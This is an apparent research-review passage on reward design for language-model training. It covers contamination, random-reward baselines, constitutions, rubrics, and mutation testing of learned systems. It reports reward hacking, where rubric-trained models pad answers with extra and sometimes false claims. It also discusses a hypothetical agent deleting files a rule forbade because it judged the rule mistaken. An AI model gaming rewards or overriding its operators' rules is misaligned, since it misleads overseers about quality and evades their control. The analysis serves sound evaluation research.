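Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5's original training data included the benchmark's test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

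They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and the gains gradually disappeared as the problems got longer. Reversing the correct rewards made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from contamination rather than mathematical strength. Their experiment supports the role of contamination better than it rules out mathematical strength. Long calculations with many decimals differ from MATH-500 in many ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, so it contained more information than a simple right-or-wrong reward. Their explanation also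 relies on clipping, which they think amplifies memorized answers because the model already gives them a high probability.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of problem and answer became less so. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues interpret this as Qwen strengthening a shortcut from a familiar problem to a stored answer while weakening its general grasp of language.

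To locate the shortcut, the researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether it then produced the right answers. The results suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to it. The researchers could raise or lower the score on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

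This is good evidence that the model recalls some answers, but weaker evidence that recall explains the whole gain. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They also chose to study MinervaMath because its score changed so much. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it completed only one of the 272 problems (0.37%). Either the model memorized those answers without the wording, or something else raised the score. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small gain on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, and they suggest it came from better formatting and existing ability.

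### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training became unstable soon afterwards. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't show similar gains, although it may well be contaminated.

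Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result is less independent of contamination than it looks. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives cleaner evidence, reporting that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, but not on others. That model also reasoned differently from Qwen, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on Qwen's habit of writing Python code without running it.

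To explain why strength helps, Chen and colleagues calculate how much useful signal a coin toss destroys. If n of the G answers in a group are right, the average loss is

n(G − n) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. A correct verifier would supply exactly n(G − n) ÷ G of signal, the same amount as the loss, so on average no signal is left for any model. The formula helps explain why random rewards disturb strong models less, but not why those models improve.

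### Random reward as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the model separately from the effect of the answers it trains on. The experiment used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had started training on a more selective data mix that included task-focused material. Each version produced a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and both versions then trained on each set with identical random rewards. The table gives the results of 16 runs for each combination of version and answer set.

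| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. The 80.0% is a little misleading, though, because that run gained 66.5 points while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 on average. When the later version trained on its own answers, the gains were spread much more widely across runs.

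These problems were newly generated, so the gains can't come from stored answers to them. A partly trained OLMo-2 could improve on easier problems, although the finished OLMo2-7B stayed flat on MATH-500, where it started at 9.0%. It is therefore too broad to conclude that OLMo doesn't benefit from random rewards.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they made the entire prompt random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction apparently brought out a way of working that random updates could strengthen, even with no problem to solve.

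One proposal is to use random rewards to test what a model can nearly do already. Early OLMo-2 checkpoints hardly improved even with correct rewards, later ones needed correct rewards to improve, and those from the task-focused stage of training could sometimes improve with random ones. Because a random reward contains no information about the answers, the model can't have learned the task from it. However, choosing the best of many runs by test score uses the right answers, so the average score across runs is a safer measure than the maximum.

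### Comparing a reward function with a coin toss

A developer can check a reward function without settling this dispute. Under every explanation, a model can improve for reasons unrelated to the verdicts, and a *random-reward baseline* estimates how much. The developer trains the same model on the same questions, but replaces the verdicts with random rewards given about as often. The difference between the two gains is what the verdicts added. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with the verdicts and 21.4 with random rewards, a difference of 7.7 points.

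The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, and *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) uses one. The 2025 paper presents a method in which a model helps to produce its own rewards. On newly generated arithmetic, the method beat the best alternative of that kind by 14.1 points. In the random-reward baseline, training brought no improvement and often did harm, so the gain probably needed an informative reward.

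The random-reward baseline needs several runs, because a single lucky one can look like a real effect. It should also use the same training questions as the run it is compared with. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that random rewards on a very broad mix of prompts could encourage every behavior equally and make the model less capable. Almost any reward function would then look good by comparison.

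A reward function can improve a model more than random rewards do and still be wrong. A verifier that accepts a random half of wrong answers would probably do so, and a reward for writing "python" might too if the developer tested only Qwen2.5-Math. Testing several model families would expose the flaw in the Python reward, since it didn't help the Llama or OLMo models in the same way.

Testing on problems published after the model's training rules out gains from memorized answers, but not from better formatting or a useful habit, so it supplements the baseline. The new problems also need to resemble the original benchmark in type and difficulty, and there have to be enough of them, because one extra right answer on a 30-question competition raises the score by 3.3 points.

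*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using random rewards to test whether benchmarks had leaked into the model's training data. It reports that random rewards brought no gains, and takes this as a sign that the benchmarks had not leaked. The results of Mao and colleagues make such a test harder to interpret. A model may fail to improve because it isn't yet good enough at the task to benefit, and it may improve even on problems written after it was trained.

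## Constitutions and written rules with gaps or conflicts

Unlike mathematics problems, most requests to a language model have no answer key. No short program can grade advice about a rash or help with a speech. Developers therefore describe in ordinary language how the model should behave, often in a long document called a *constitution* or a *model specification*. This document is a fixed rule, like an equation or a safety filter, but a person or a model has to interpret it before it can affect training. A sensible interpreter may repair its mistakes without telling anyone.

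### How written rules enter training

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods for training models to follow written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticizes it against a principle from the constitution and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model judges answers by the same principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In deliberative alignment, a later method, the model learns to reason through the safety specification before it answers.

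OpenAI's 2024 rule-based rewards method breaks rules into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains profanity" or "discusses illegal activities". Further rules rank the possible combinations of these statements, and the resulting score becomes part of the reward. Suppose refusing a dangerous request earns 1 point, but the developers forget to write a statement about insulting the user. A polite refusal and a scornful one then get the same score. If the developers add this score to a reward learned from people's preferences, the polite refusal will probably still score higher overall, and nobody will notice the missing statement.

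Developers also write *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria with points, usually a separate list for each question. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = points earned ÷ total positive points

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rubric for a question about reinforcement learning. An answer gets 3 points for a clear step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining the agent, environment and reward, and loses 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. An answer that does all three scores (3 + 6 − 7) ÷ 9, or 0.22. If the rubric's author had left out the penalty, the same answer would score 1.

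### Corrections that nobody writes down

Suppose a constitution contains the rule "present every side of a question equally". Its writers meant the rule only for contested questions but didn't say so. Taken literally, it requires giving equal weight to the cases for and against 7 being a prime number.

A pretrained model has learned from enough human writing to answer with a plain yes, so it may never give a two-sided answer in training. If it did, a grading model or human annotator would probably not prefer that answer. Each supplies the missing condition from general knowledge, which is a signal independent of the document. The model behaves as the writers intended, and the mistake stays in the document. This is compensation, although some of it can come from the graders and annotators.

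A mistake can also have no effect because the model's answers are too similar. In GRPO, a criterion that every answer in a group meets, or that none meets, cancels out. *RuACT* (2026) reports that 60.88% of the question–criterion pairs it observed were inactive in this way. A mistake in an inactive criterion has no effect until some answers meet it and others don't.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives direct evidence that people replace written rules with their own judgement. It studied content moderation rules, of which the harassment rules alone run to more than 300 lines. Annotators who worked from the full rules still flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, without following the required decision steps. For nonviolent crime, three annotators did not all agree on the label for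 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models using the same document. The annotators' intuition made their labels less faithful to the rules, but if the rules had been wrong, the same intuition could have hidden the error.

The evidence about models' existing tendencies is less direct. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked models to rank 16 values, put each model's ranking into its prompt, and checked whether its choices in dilemmas followed the ranking more closely. A few models improved, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. The written ranking often failed to override the models' tendencies. This doesn't show that a constitution would fail in the same way, because training on a document is a much stronger intervention than adding a list to a prompt.

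### Requests that force a choice between values

A flaw in a rule can go unnoticed only if sensible readers all repair it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where the repairs differ. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which the two values conflict, then two more versions in which the user leans towards one value or the other. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 requests.

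In one scenario, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Here "task adherence" conflicts with "business optimization".

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, most of them current in 2025, answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6). A model then scored the real answers on this scale. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the disagreement score.

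Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 for task adherence in the cloud example, and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for business optimization. The standard deviations are about 2.1 and 0.9, and the disagreement score is the larger of the two, 2.1. Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 1.5 or more as high, which is only possible when at least two models are 3 or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

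They then checked whether disagreement was a sign of faults in the rules, using OpenAI's specification, the only detailed public one they could find. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Answers the judges found ambiguous counted as failures. Their reasoning was that if five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass.

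| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Each column covers 1,000 requests. The contrast was sharper when Zhang and colleagues grouped requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement.

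The five models failed together far more often than chance would explain. All five complied 17.9% of the time, and all five failed 5.1% of the time. If they failed independently and equally often, that compliance rate would imply that all five fail only about 0.2% of the time. A specification that contradicts itself would produce such shared failures, but so would difficult requests or a flaw that all five models acquired in training. Zhang and colleagues support the first explanation with examples, including one where helping the user would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions".

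The judges are the weakest part of the method. Pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, and chance alone would produce about 52%, given how often each judge flagged an answer. The resulting kappa of 0.42 is only moderate agreement. When one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as a failure, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The link between disagreement and failure looks solid, but the number of requests that expose a real fault in the rules is very uncertain.

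Some of the judges' disagreements reveal gaps in the specification. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while another failed it because it deliberately omitted well-established theories. The specification asks for factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether an omission can violate it.

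### Why agreement doesn't prove that a rule is clear

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Disagreement was therefore low, but the refusals conflicted with the specification's principle that "no topic is off limits". In a similar example in the specification, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns.

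The models reached these refusals through a shared reading that isn't in the document, much as they would refuse to debate whether 7 is prime, though many people would think the refusals sensible. The disagreement score can't detect this because the standard deviation is zero whenever all five scores match, whether they are all 1 or all 6.

The judges can also agree that every answer complies even when the answers differ a lot in quality. When a user asked how to build self-defense tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, and others offered no alternatives. The judges passed them all, because the specification doesn't distinguish a helpful refusal from a bare one.

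Models from one developer have much of their training in common, but using several developers' models only partly solves the problem. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. A common formula for n equally correlated votes is

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44.

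Berlin and Swanda still think that comparing models from different vendors is the best available test, because models from the same family share biases. In their method, when two vendors' models label a conversation differently, an AI system traces the difference to a particular section of the rules, explains the ambiguity and drafts new wording. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft, and the system repeats the test. For harassment, a series of these changes raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65.

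GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the content was harassing in 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, but in only 1.5 when given the full, detailed rules. In most of the remaining disagreements that the researchers checked by hand, the models cited different clauses of the same document. More than 20 disagreements involved a rule about slurs and an exception for educational material. A teacher's question about the history of a slur could fall under either, and a sentence giving one of them priority could fix the conflict.

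The method finds vague rules but doesn't detect wrong ones. If someone wrote "flag all criticism of public figures" by mistake, every model could apply the rule in the same way, so disagreement would fall to zero and the rule would look excellent.

### Training on deliberately faulty rubrics

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Berlin and Swanda both tested models that had already been trained. They show where rules are unclear, but not how a faulty rule affects training, because nobody trained these models on a constitution with a known mistake for comparison. There is much less evidence from that kind of training, and the closest experiment used rubrics.

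Zhou and colleagues damaged rubrics on purpose and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with each version. The training questions came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The researchers then used the correct rubrics to score the models on 500 conversations held out of training.

| Rubrics used in training | Score with the correct rubrics |
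|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.4 |
| Correct | 52.0 |
| Contradictory | 46.8 |
| Ambiguous | 43.7 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 |
| Negated | 4.3 |

Correct rubrics raised the score by 28.6 points. The model still achieved 82% of that gain with contradictory rubrics, 71% with ambiguous ones and 69% with half the criteria missing. A team that had only the damaged rubrics would see the score almost double and probably conclude the rubrics were good. It could detect the loss only by comparing its score with the score from the correct rubrics.

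The loss is probably small partly because good medical answers have many qualities in common, so an answer that meets the remaining criteria will often meet some of the missing ones too. The grading instructions also protect training from one kind of overly literal reading, because an answer doesn't have to mention every example listed after "such as" or "including" in a criterion.

Sensible interpretation did not correct the negated rubrics. The model presumably had enough medical knowledge to tell good advice from bad, but it complied with the rubrics and learned to give answers that physicians' criteria would score far below its original ones. The grading model checked each criterion as written, and the reward was the trained model's only guide to what the developers wanted. Gupta and Joshi compare this grading to a verifier that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. They give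 the score as 2.9, whereas Zhou and colleagues report 4.3 with ordinary rubric training and 8.2 with their own method. That method also shows the model some of the criteria during training.

On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the model scored 61.8 before training and 61.2 after training on negated rubrics. Someone who used only this test would have missed a complete reversal of the rules. The training changed what the model tells a patient, but apparently not its ability to pick the right answer in an exam.

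A rubric applies to one question and lists specific points, while a constitution covers every conversation and leaves far more to interpretation. A model's earlier training might also make a negated principle such as "be dishonest" harder to instill than a negated medical checklist. The experiment therefore shows that training can follow reversed written rules, but it doesn't show how a large model would respond to one bad clause in a long document.

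### A better grader with an incomplete rubric

Gaps also occur in rubrics that nobody has damaged. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grading model's errors from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. The strong grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria.

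They then showed the panel two answers to each question, one from the model before training and one from the model after. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether statements are true or penalize something undesirable carried 8.6%.

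During training, the share of "containing" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying each change by its weight gives a rough estimate of its effect on the reward, with the rise adding about 13.4 points and the fall subtracting about 0.2. The model could earn more by writing longer answers with more claims, even when some of those claims were false. This exploits a gap in the rubric, unlike the grader errors in *MetaRubric* (2026), where graders gave credit for content that wasn't in the answer.

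In the medical runs, a stronger grader reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, but it could not add a criterion that the rubric's author had left out. With the strong grader, the score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, kept rising until the end of training, so it didn't reveal the problem. The score probably rose because HealthBench's own rubrics give 76.1% of their weight to things an answer should contain.

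These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel's judgement without a rubric is not a definitive measure of quality. Models used as judges may be biased against long answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and tested some other explanations. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore their appropriateness, and a judge from another model family ranked them in the same order.

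That paper attributes much of the loss to how the reward adds up the criteria. When each criterion earns separate points, a model can collect them one by one without producing a good answer. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn its points, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge consider the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Missing criteria therefore don't explain all of the loss. The addition formula is also part of the fixed rule, but someone who checked only the wording of the criteria would not examine it.

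### Whether a model should read past a bad rule

Sometimes a model can tell that a rule, taken literally, would defeat its own purpose. People disagree about what it should do then.

One view is that the model should use judgement, because no document can anticipate every case and literal reading produces obvious failures. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a rubric based on a literal reading of the request "improve my Spanish", which rewards beginner vocabulary lists whatever the context. It recommends that rubric writers read several answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria. Under OpenAI's specification, models should respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, like a conscientious employee who may politely push back.

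Careful readers can find different intentions in the same text. A user asked a model to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a judge in Zhang and colleagues' study, approved the refusal, citing the principle about letter and spirit. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the refusal broke the specification, which lets users have their own material transformed. Both arguments are reasonable, so telling a model to follow the spirit of the rules doesn't determine what it will do.

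The opposite view is that a model should stop when it can't finish a task within the rules. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the draft as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to show how well such a rule works.

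Suppose an administrator forbids an AI agent to delete anything in a certain folder, forgetting that the folder also holds temporary files. The agent's task is to free some disk space, and the temporary files are the only ones that aren't needed. If the agent uses its judgement, deletes them and reports success, the administrator never learns that the rule is too broad. An agent that stops and reports why leaves the disk full, but the administrator finds out about the mistake. Stopping is also safer if the files only look temporary and the administrator had a good reason for the rule.

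A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the rule really is wrong in the case at hand. Suppose stopping costs 1 if the rule is wrong and nothing if it is right, while ignoring the rule costs 20 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Ignoring it has the lower expected cost only if

20 × (1 − p) < p

which means that p must be above 20/21, or about 95%. If the two mistakes are equally costly, as they might be when someone asks for Spanish lessons, 50% is enough. The case for stopping is therefore strongest for rules that limit what an agent may do, and weakest for rules about how to write a helpful answer. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of discovering a bad rule, which favors stopping.

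Stopping helps only if the model recognizes the conflict. The model trained on negated rubrics had no instruction to disobey or task to abandon, and it learned the behavior that earned reward. Strictness also has a drawback when rules are often wrong, because people who see an agent fail repeatedly may loosen its rules or give the work to a less careful agent. One compromise is for the model to stop and propose the reading it thinks the writers intended. The writers can then correct the document or explain why a rule that looks wrong is right.

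## Tests that reveal a hidden rule error

When a bad rule makes an agent stop, people notice the problem. An error in an equation, a safety filter or an answer checker causes no such visible failure, so a team that doubts its rule has to look for the error itself, even if the score is high.

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no training: running the rule alone, replacing the learned part, and changing the rule while keeping the learned part fixed. Putting known errors into the rule and retraining takes far more compute, but it is the only way to measure how many errors the team's usual tests would miss. Tests outside the range where the learned part can correct an error come last, because the retrained copies help show whether these tests work. A team that can't retrain can run them right after the first group.

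### Running the rule by itself

The team runs the rule without the learned part on inputs for which people have worked out the right answers. A hidden error then shows up as a wrong output. One input was enough to reveal the error in the rule that returned 3x instead of 2x.

Rarer errors take more test inputs to find. If a rule is wrong on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the error is (1 − q)ⁿ. For an error that affects 1% of inputs, 300 random inputs give about a 95% chance of finding it.

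Well-chosen inputs can reveal errors that random ones miss. One verifier in Xin's audit accepted answers that were off by one, but only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Thousands of small sums would not have revealed this, but a single test with a correct answer of 10,000 and a submitted answer of 10,001 would have. Testing both sides of every threshold in the rule is therefore worthwhile.

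Checking a rule's output takes a person some hours. The check fails when the checker shares the programmer's misunderstanding or works out the expected answers from the rule itself. It also doesn't suit rules whose output nobody can check, such as a rule for how an underground water store drains.

### Replacing the learned part

The next test replaces the network's output with known values and runs the rest of the system as usual. In a system that reads digits, the program gets the true digits. If the program is right, the score should stay the same or rise. A fall suggests that the network was compensating for an error in the program. With the adder that adds 2 too much, the system can score 81% using an adapted network, but it scores zero using the true digits.

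The warehouse robot's learned policy avoided the aisle with the oil, so the safety filter was never tested on it. A scripted robot that always takes that aisle would fall on 20% of its trips, which gives an 89% chance of at least one fall in ten trips. To test an answer checker, the team can submit answers whose quality it already knows, including odd ones such as a single bracket.

The main difficulty is getting the true intermediate values, which people may have to label by hand. Poor labels can lower the score even when the rule is right. Where no true values exist, as in the river models, the size or entropy of the correction is a partial substitute.

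Replacing the learned part can completely miss compliance, where the network has learned to go along with the faulty rule. If the training answers came from that rule, the network had no error to correct, so removing it doesn't change the output.

### Changing the rule at test time

A team can also keep the trained network fixed and change the rule. If the score hardly changes, the system barely uses the rule, so an error in it could easily go unnoticed. If the score rises, the original rule was probably wrong.

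If performance falls when someone changes the rule, the system depends on the rule, but the rule may still be wrong. A network that has adapted to a faulty rule also fails when someone replaces it with the correct one.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used this kind of test in *Beyond Accuracy* to check whether a language model follows a rule in its prompt. The model had to turn an English request into a database query. The rule was the database's *schema*, a line that names its table and columns. One request was for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", but in the schema, the column is named "website" and the table "backup", so the model should need the schema to write the query.

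They trained two copies of a very small language model, one with the schema in every training example and one without it.

| Schema in training | Schema in the test | Queries exactly right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model that was never given a schema still got 93.5% of the names right, presumably because it had learned which names usually go with which requests. A high score on names therefore doesn't show that a model uses the schema.

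Habibi and colleagues then compared 100 pairs of prompts that differed by one word in the schema. Some changes swapped related words, such as "price" and "cost", and others swapped unrelated ones, such as "mouse" and "car". They measured how much each change shifted the model's preference between the correct word and the wrong one. The average shift was 1.88 for the model trained with schemas and 0.65 for the other. (These figures differ by 1.23, but a table in the paper gives the overall difference as 0.93.)

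A stricter test had three conditions. The shift had to be large enough. Copying the model's internal activations at that word from the clean prompt into the corrupted one had to undo at least 90% of the shift. The layer where this worked had to be the same as in most other examples. The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of the pairs and the other model on 59%.

A pass rate of 59% is high for a model that never trained with a schema. Any word in a prompt can influence what a model writes next, and the test counts shifts in either direction, so passing it is weak evidence that a model follows the rule. Comparing the two models is more useful, but most teams don't have a second copy trained without the rule.

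Removing the schema separated the models more clearly. The model trained without schemas got 72.1% of queries exactly right, while the other got 0.0%. Some of the other model's failure may come from the unfamiliar prompt, since adding a schema cut the score of the model trained without schemas from 72.1% to 10.4%. Swapping one valid schema for another would keep the format the same and give a fairer test.

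Changing the rule at test time needs only one evaluation per change. This test doesn't work for rules that act only during training, such as reward checkers, because the finished system no longer contains them.

### Seeding errors and retraining

The nonsense river model, the faulty verifiers and the negated rubrics were all seeded errors. Software engineers seed errors systematically in *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with a small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The changed copies are called *mutants*, and the kinds of change are called *mutation operators*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests detect, so it measures the quality of the tests, not of the program.

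In ordinary software, this score is a reasonable guide to how well tests find real faults. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* describes experiments with 357 real faults in five programs. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much code they ran.

Individual mutants are much less reliable. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real faults. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault, judged by which tests failed and why.

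*DeepMutation* (2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks by changing the training data or the training program and then retraining. Its operators weren't meant to imitate human mistakes. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) based its 24 operators on studies of real faults. These operators include deleting training data, changing labels, lowering the learning rate and replacing the loss function.

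Each system's full test set was compared with a weaker one that left out the most revealing inputs. For handwritten digits, the weaker set kept only the 4,813 of 10,000 images that the network classified with complete confidence.

| System | Mutation score, weak test set | Mutation score, full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12% | 100% |
| Speaker recognition | 47% | 85% |
| Steering a simulated car | 0% | 77% |
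| Estimating where an eye is looking | 62% | 93% |

Tests on the easy half of the digit images missed almost all the seeded faults. An acceptance test that contains only routine cases would probably miss most faults too.

These scores exclude faults that were undetectable on the training data and operators with very noisy results. Across five systems, 280 of the 670 settings (42%) were detectable on that data. The tool deliberately searches for settings that are just barely detectable, so 42% isn't a natural detection rate.

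In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) did the same for reinforcement learning. They derived 15 operators from faults that developers had reported and built eight of them into a tool, including operators that shorten the training, change how much the agent explores and change how much it values future rewards. The average share of settings detectable in the training situations ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the task and learning algorithm.

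The lowest figure came from the PPO algorithm on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. Shortened training was detectable in one of five settings with PPO and in four of five with another algorithm, DQN. The counts were the same when the value of future rewards was changed. Five settings is a small sample, but the result suggests that the learning algorithm can affect detection as much as the fault does.

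Most of these operators change the training process, not a fixed rule. Thomas and colleagues also proposed operators that make rewards rarer or change their scale, but left them out of the tool because they need custom code for each task. Teams therefore have to write the operators closest to a rule error themselves. Useful errors to insert into a fixed rule include a wrong constant, a missing condition, a reversed inequality, a wrong unit and a tolerance that is too loose.

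### Why one quick run is not enough

Only retraining the network with the faulty rule shows whether an acceptance test would have caught the error if the programmer had made it originally. Suppose a network trained with a correct adder reads every digit correctly, and a team then changes the adder to add 2 too much. If the network stays frozen, the score falls from 100% to zero, and the test appears excellent at catching rule errors. If the network trains from the start with the faulty adder, it can recover most of that score, which makes the error harder to detect.

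Faster methods don't answer this question. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) creates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime by editing a trained network, so the network has no chance to adapt to the error. Continuing to train the existing network with the faulty rule is a compromise that takes less compute than training a new one, but the existing network has already adapted to the old rule and may adapt less to the faulty one than a new network would.

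Training is random, so the test needs several runs of each version, each with a different *random seed*, a number that determines details such as the network's starting parameters. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a rule error lowers the average score by 1 point. With one run with the error and one without, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.71 points, so a 1-point drop could easily be chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.32 points, and the drop is about three times that. With too few runs, random variation can obscure the drop and make it look as if the learned components hid the error.

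A team also needs to decide in advance what counts as detection. Humbatova and colleagues trained every version 20 times and required a statistically significant difference of at least half a standard deviation. Thomas and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents and required a significant difference in at least half of them. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that the definition can change which faults count as detected.

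Thomas and colleagues ignored pairs in which the mutant did better than the original. A test of a cost limit should also count these pairs, because an error that makes the limit too lax usually raises the reward.

### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

A seeded error, or mutant, can be of a realistic type and still behave differently from a real error. *TensorMutation* (2026) reports that 11 DeepCrime operators cover at least one fault type in 54 of 67 real faults (81%). *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) used 86 real faults to compare behaviour, checking which test inputs the network got wrong with each mutant and with its matching real fault.

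Suppose 20 inputs expose a mutant, 30 expose a real fault, and 10 expose both. Half of the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault, but the overlap is only 10 of the 40 distinct inputs, or 0.25. When faults were seeded before training, more than half of the inputs that exposed the mutant also exposed the real fault for most operators, while the median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25. Mutants made by editing trained networks were even less realistic.

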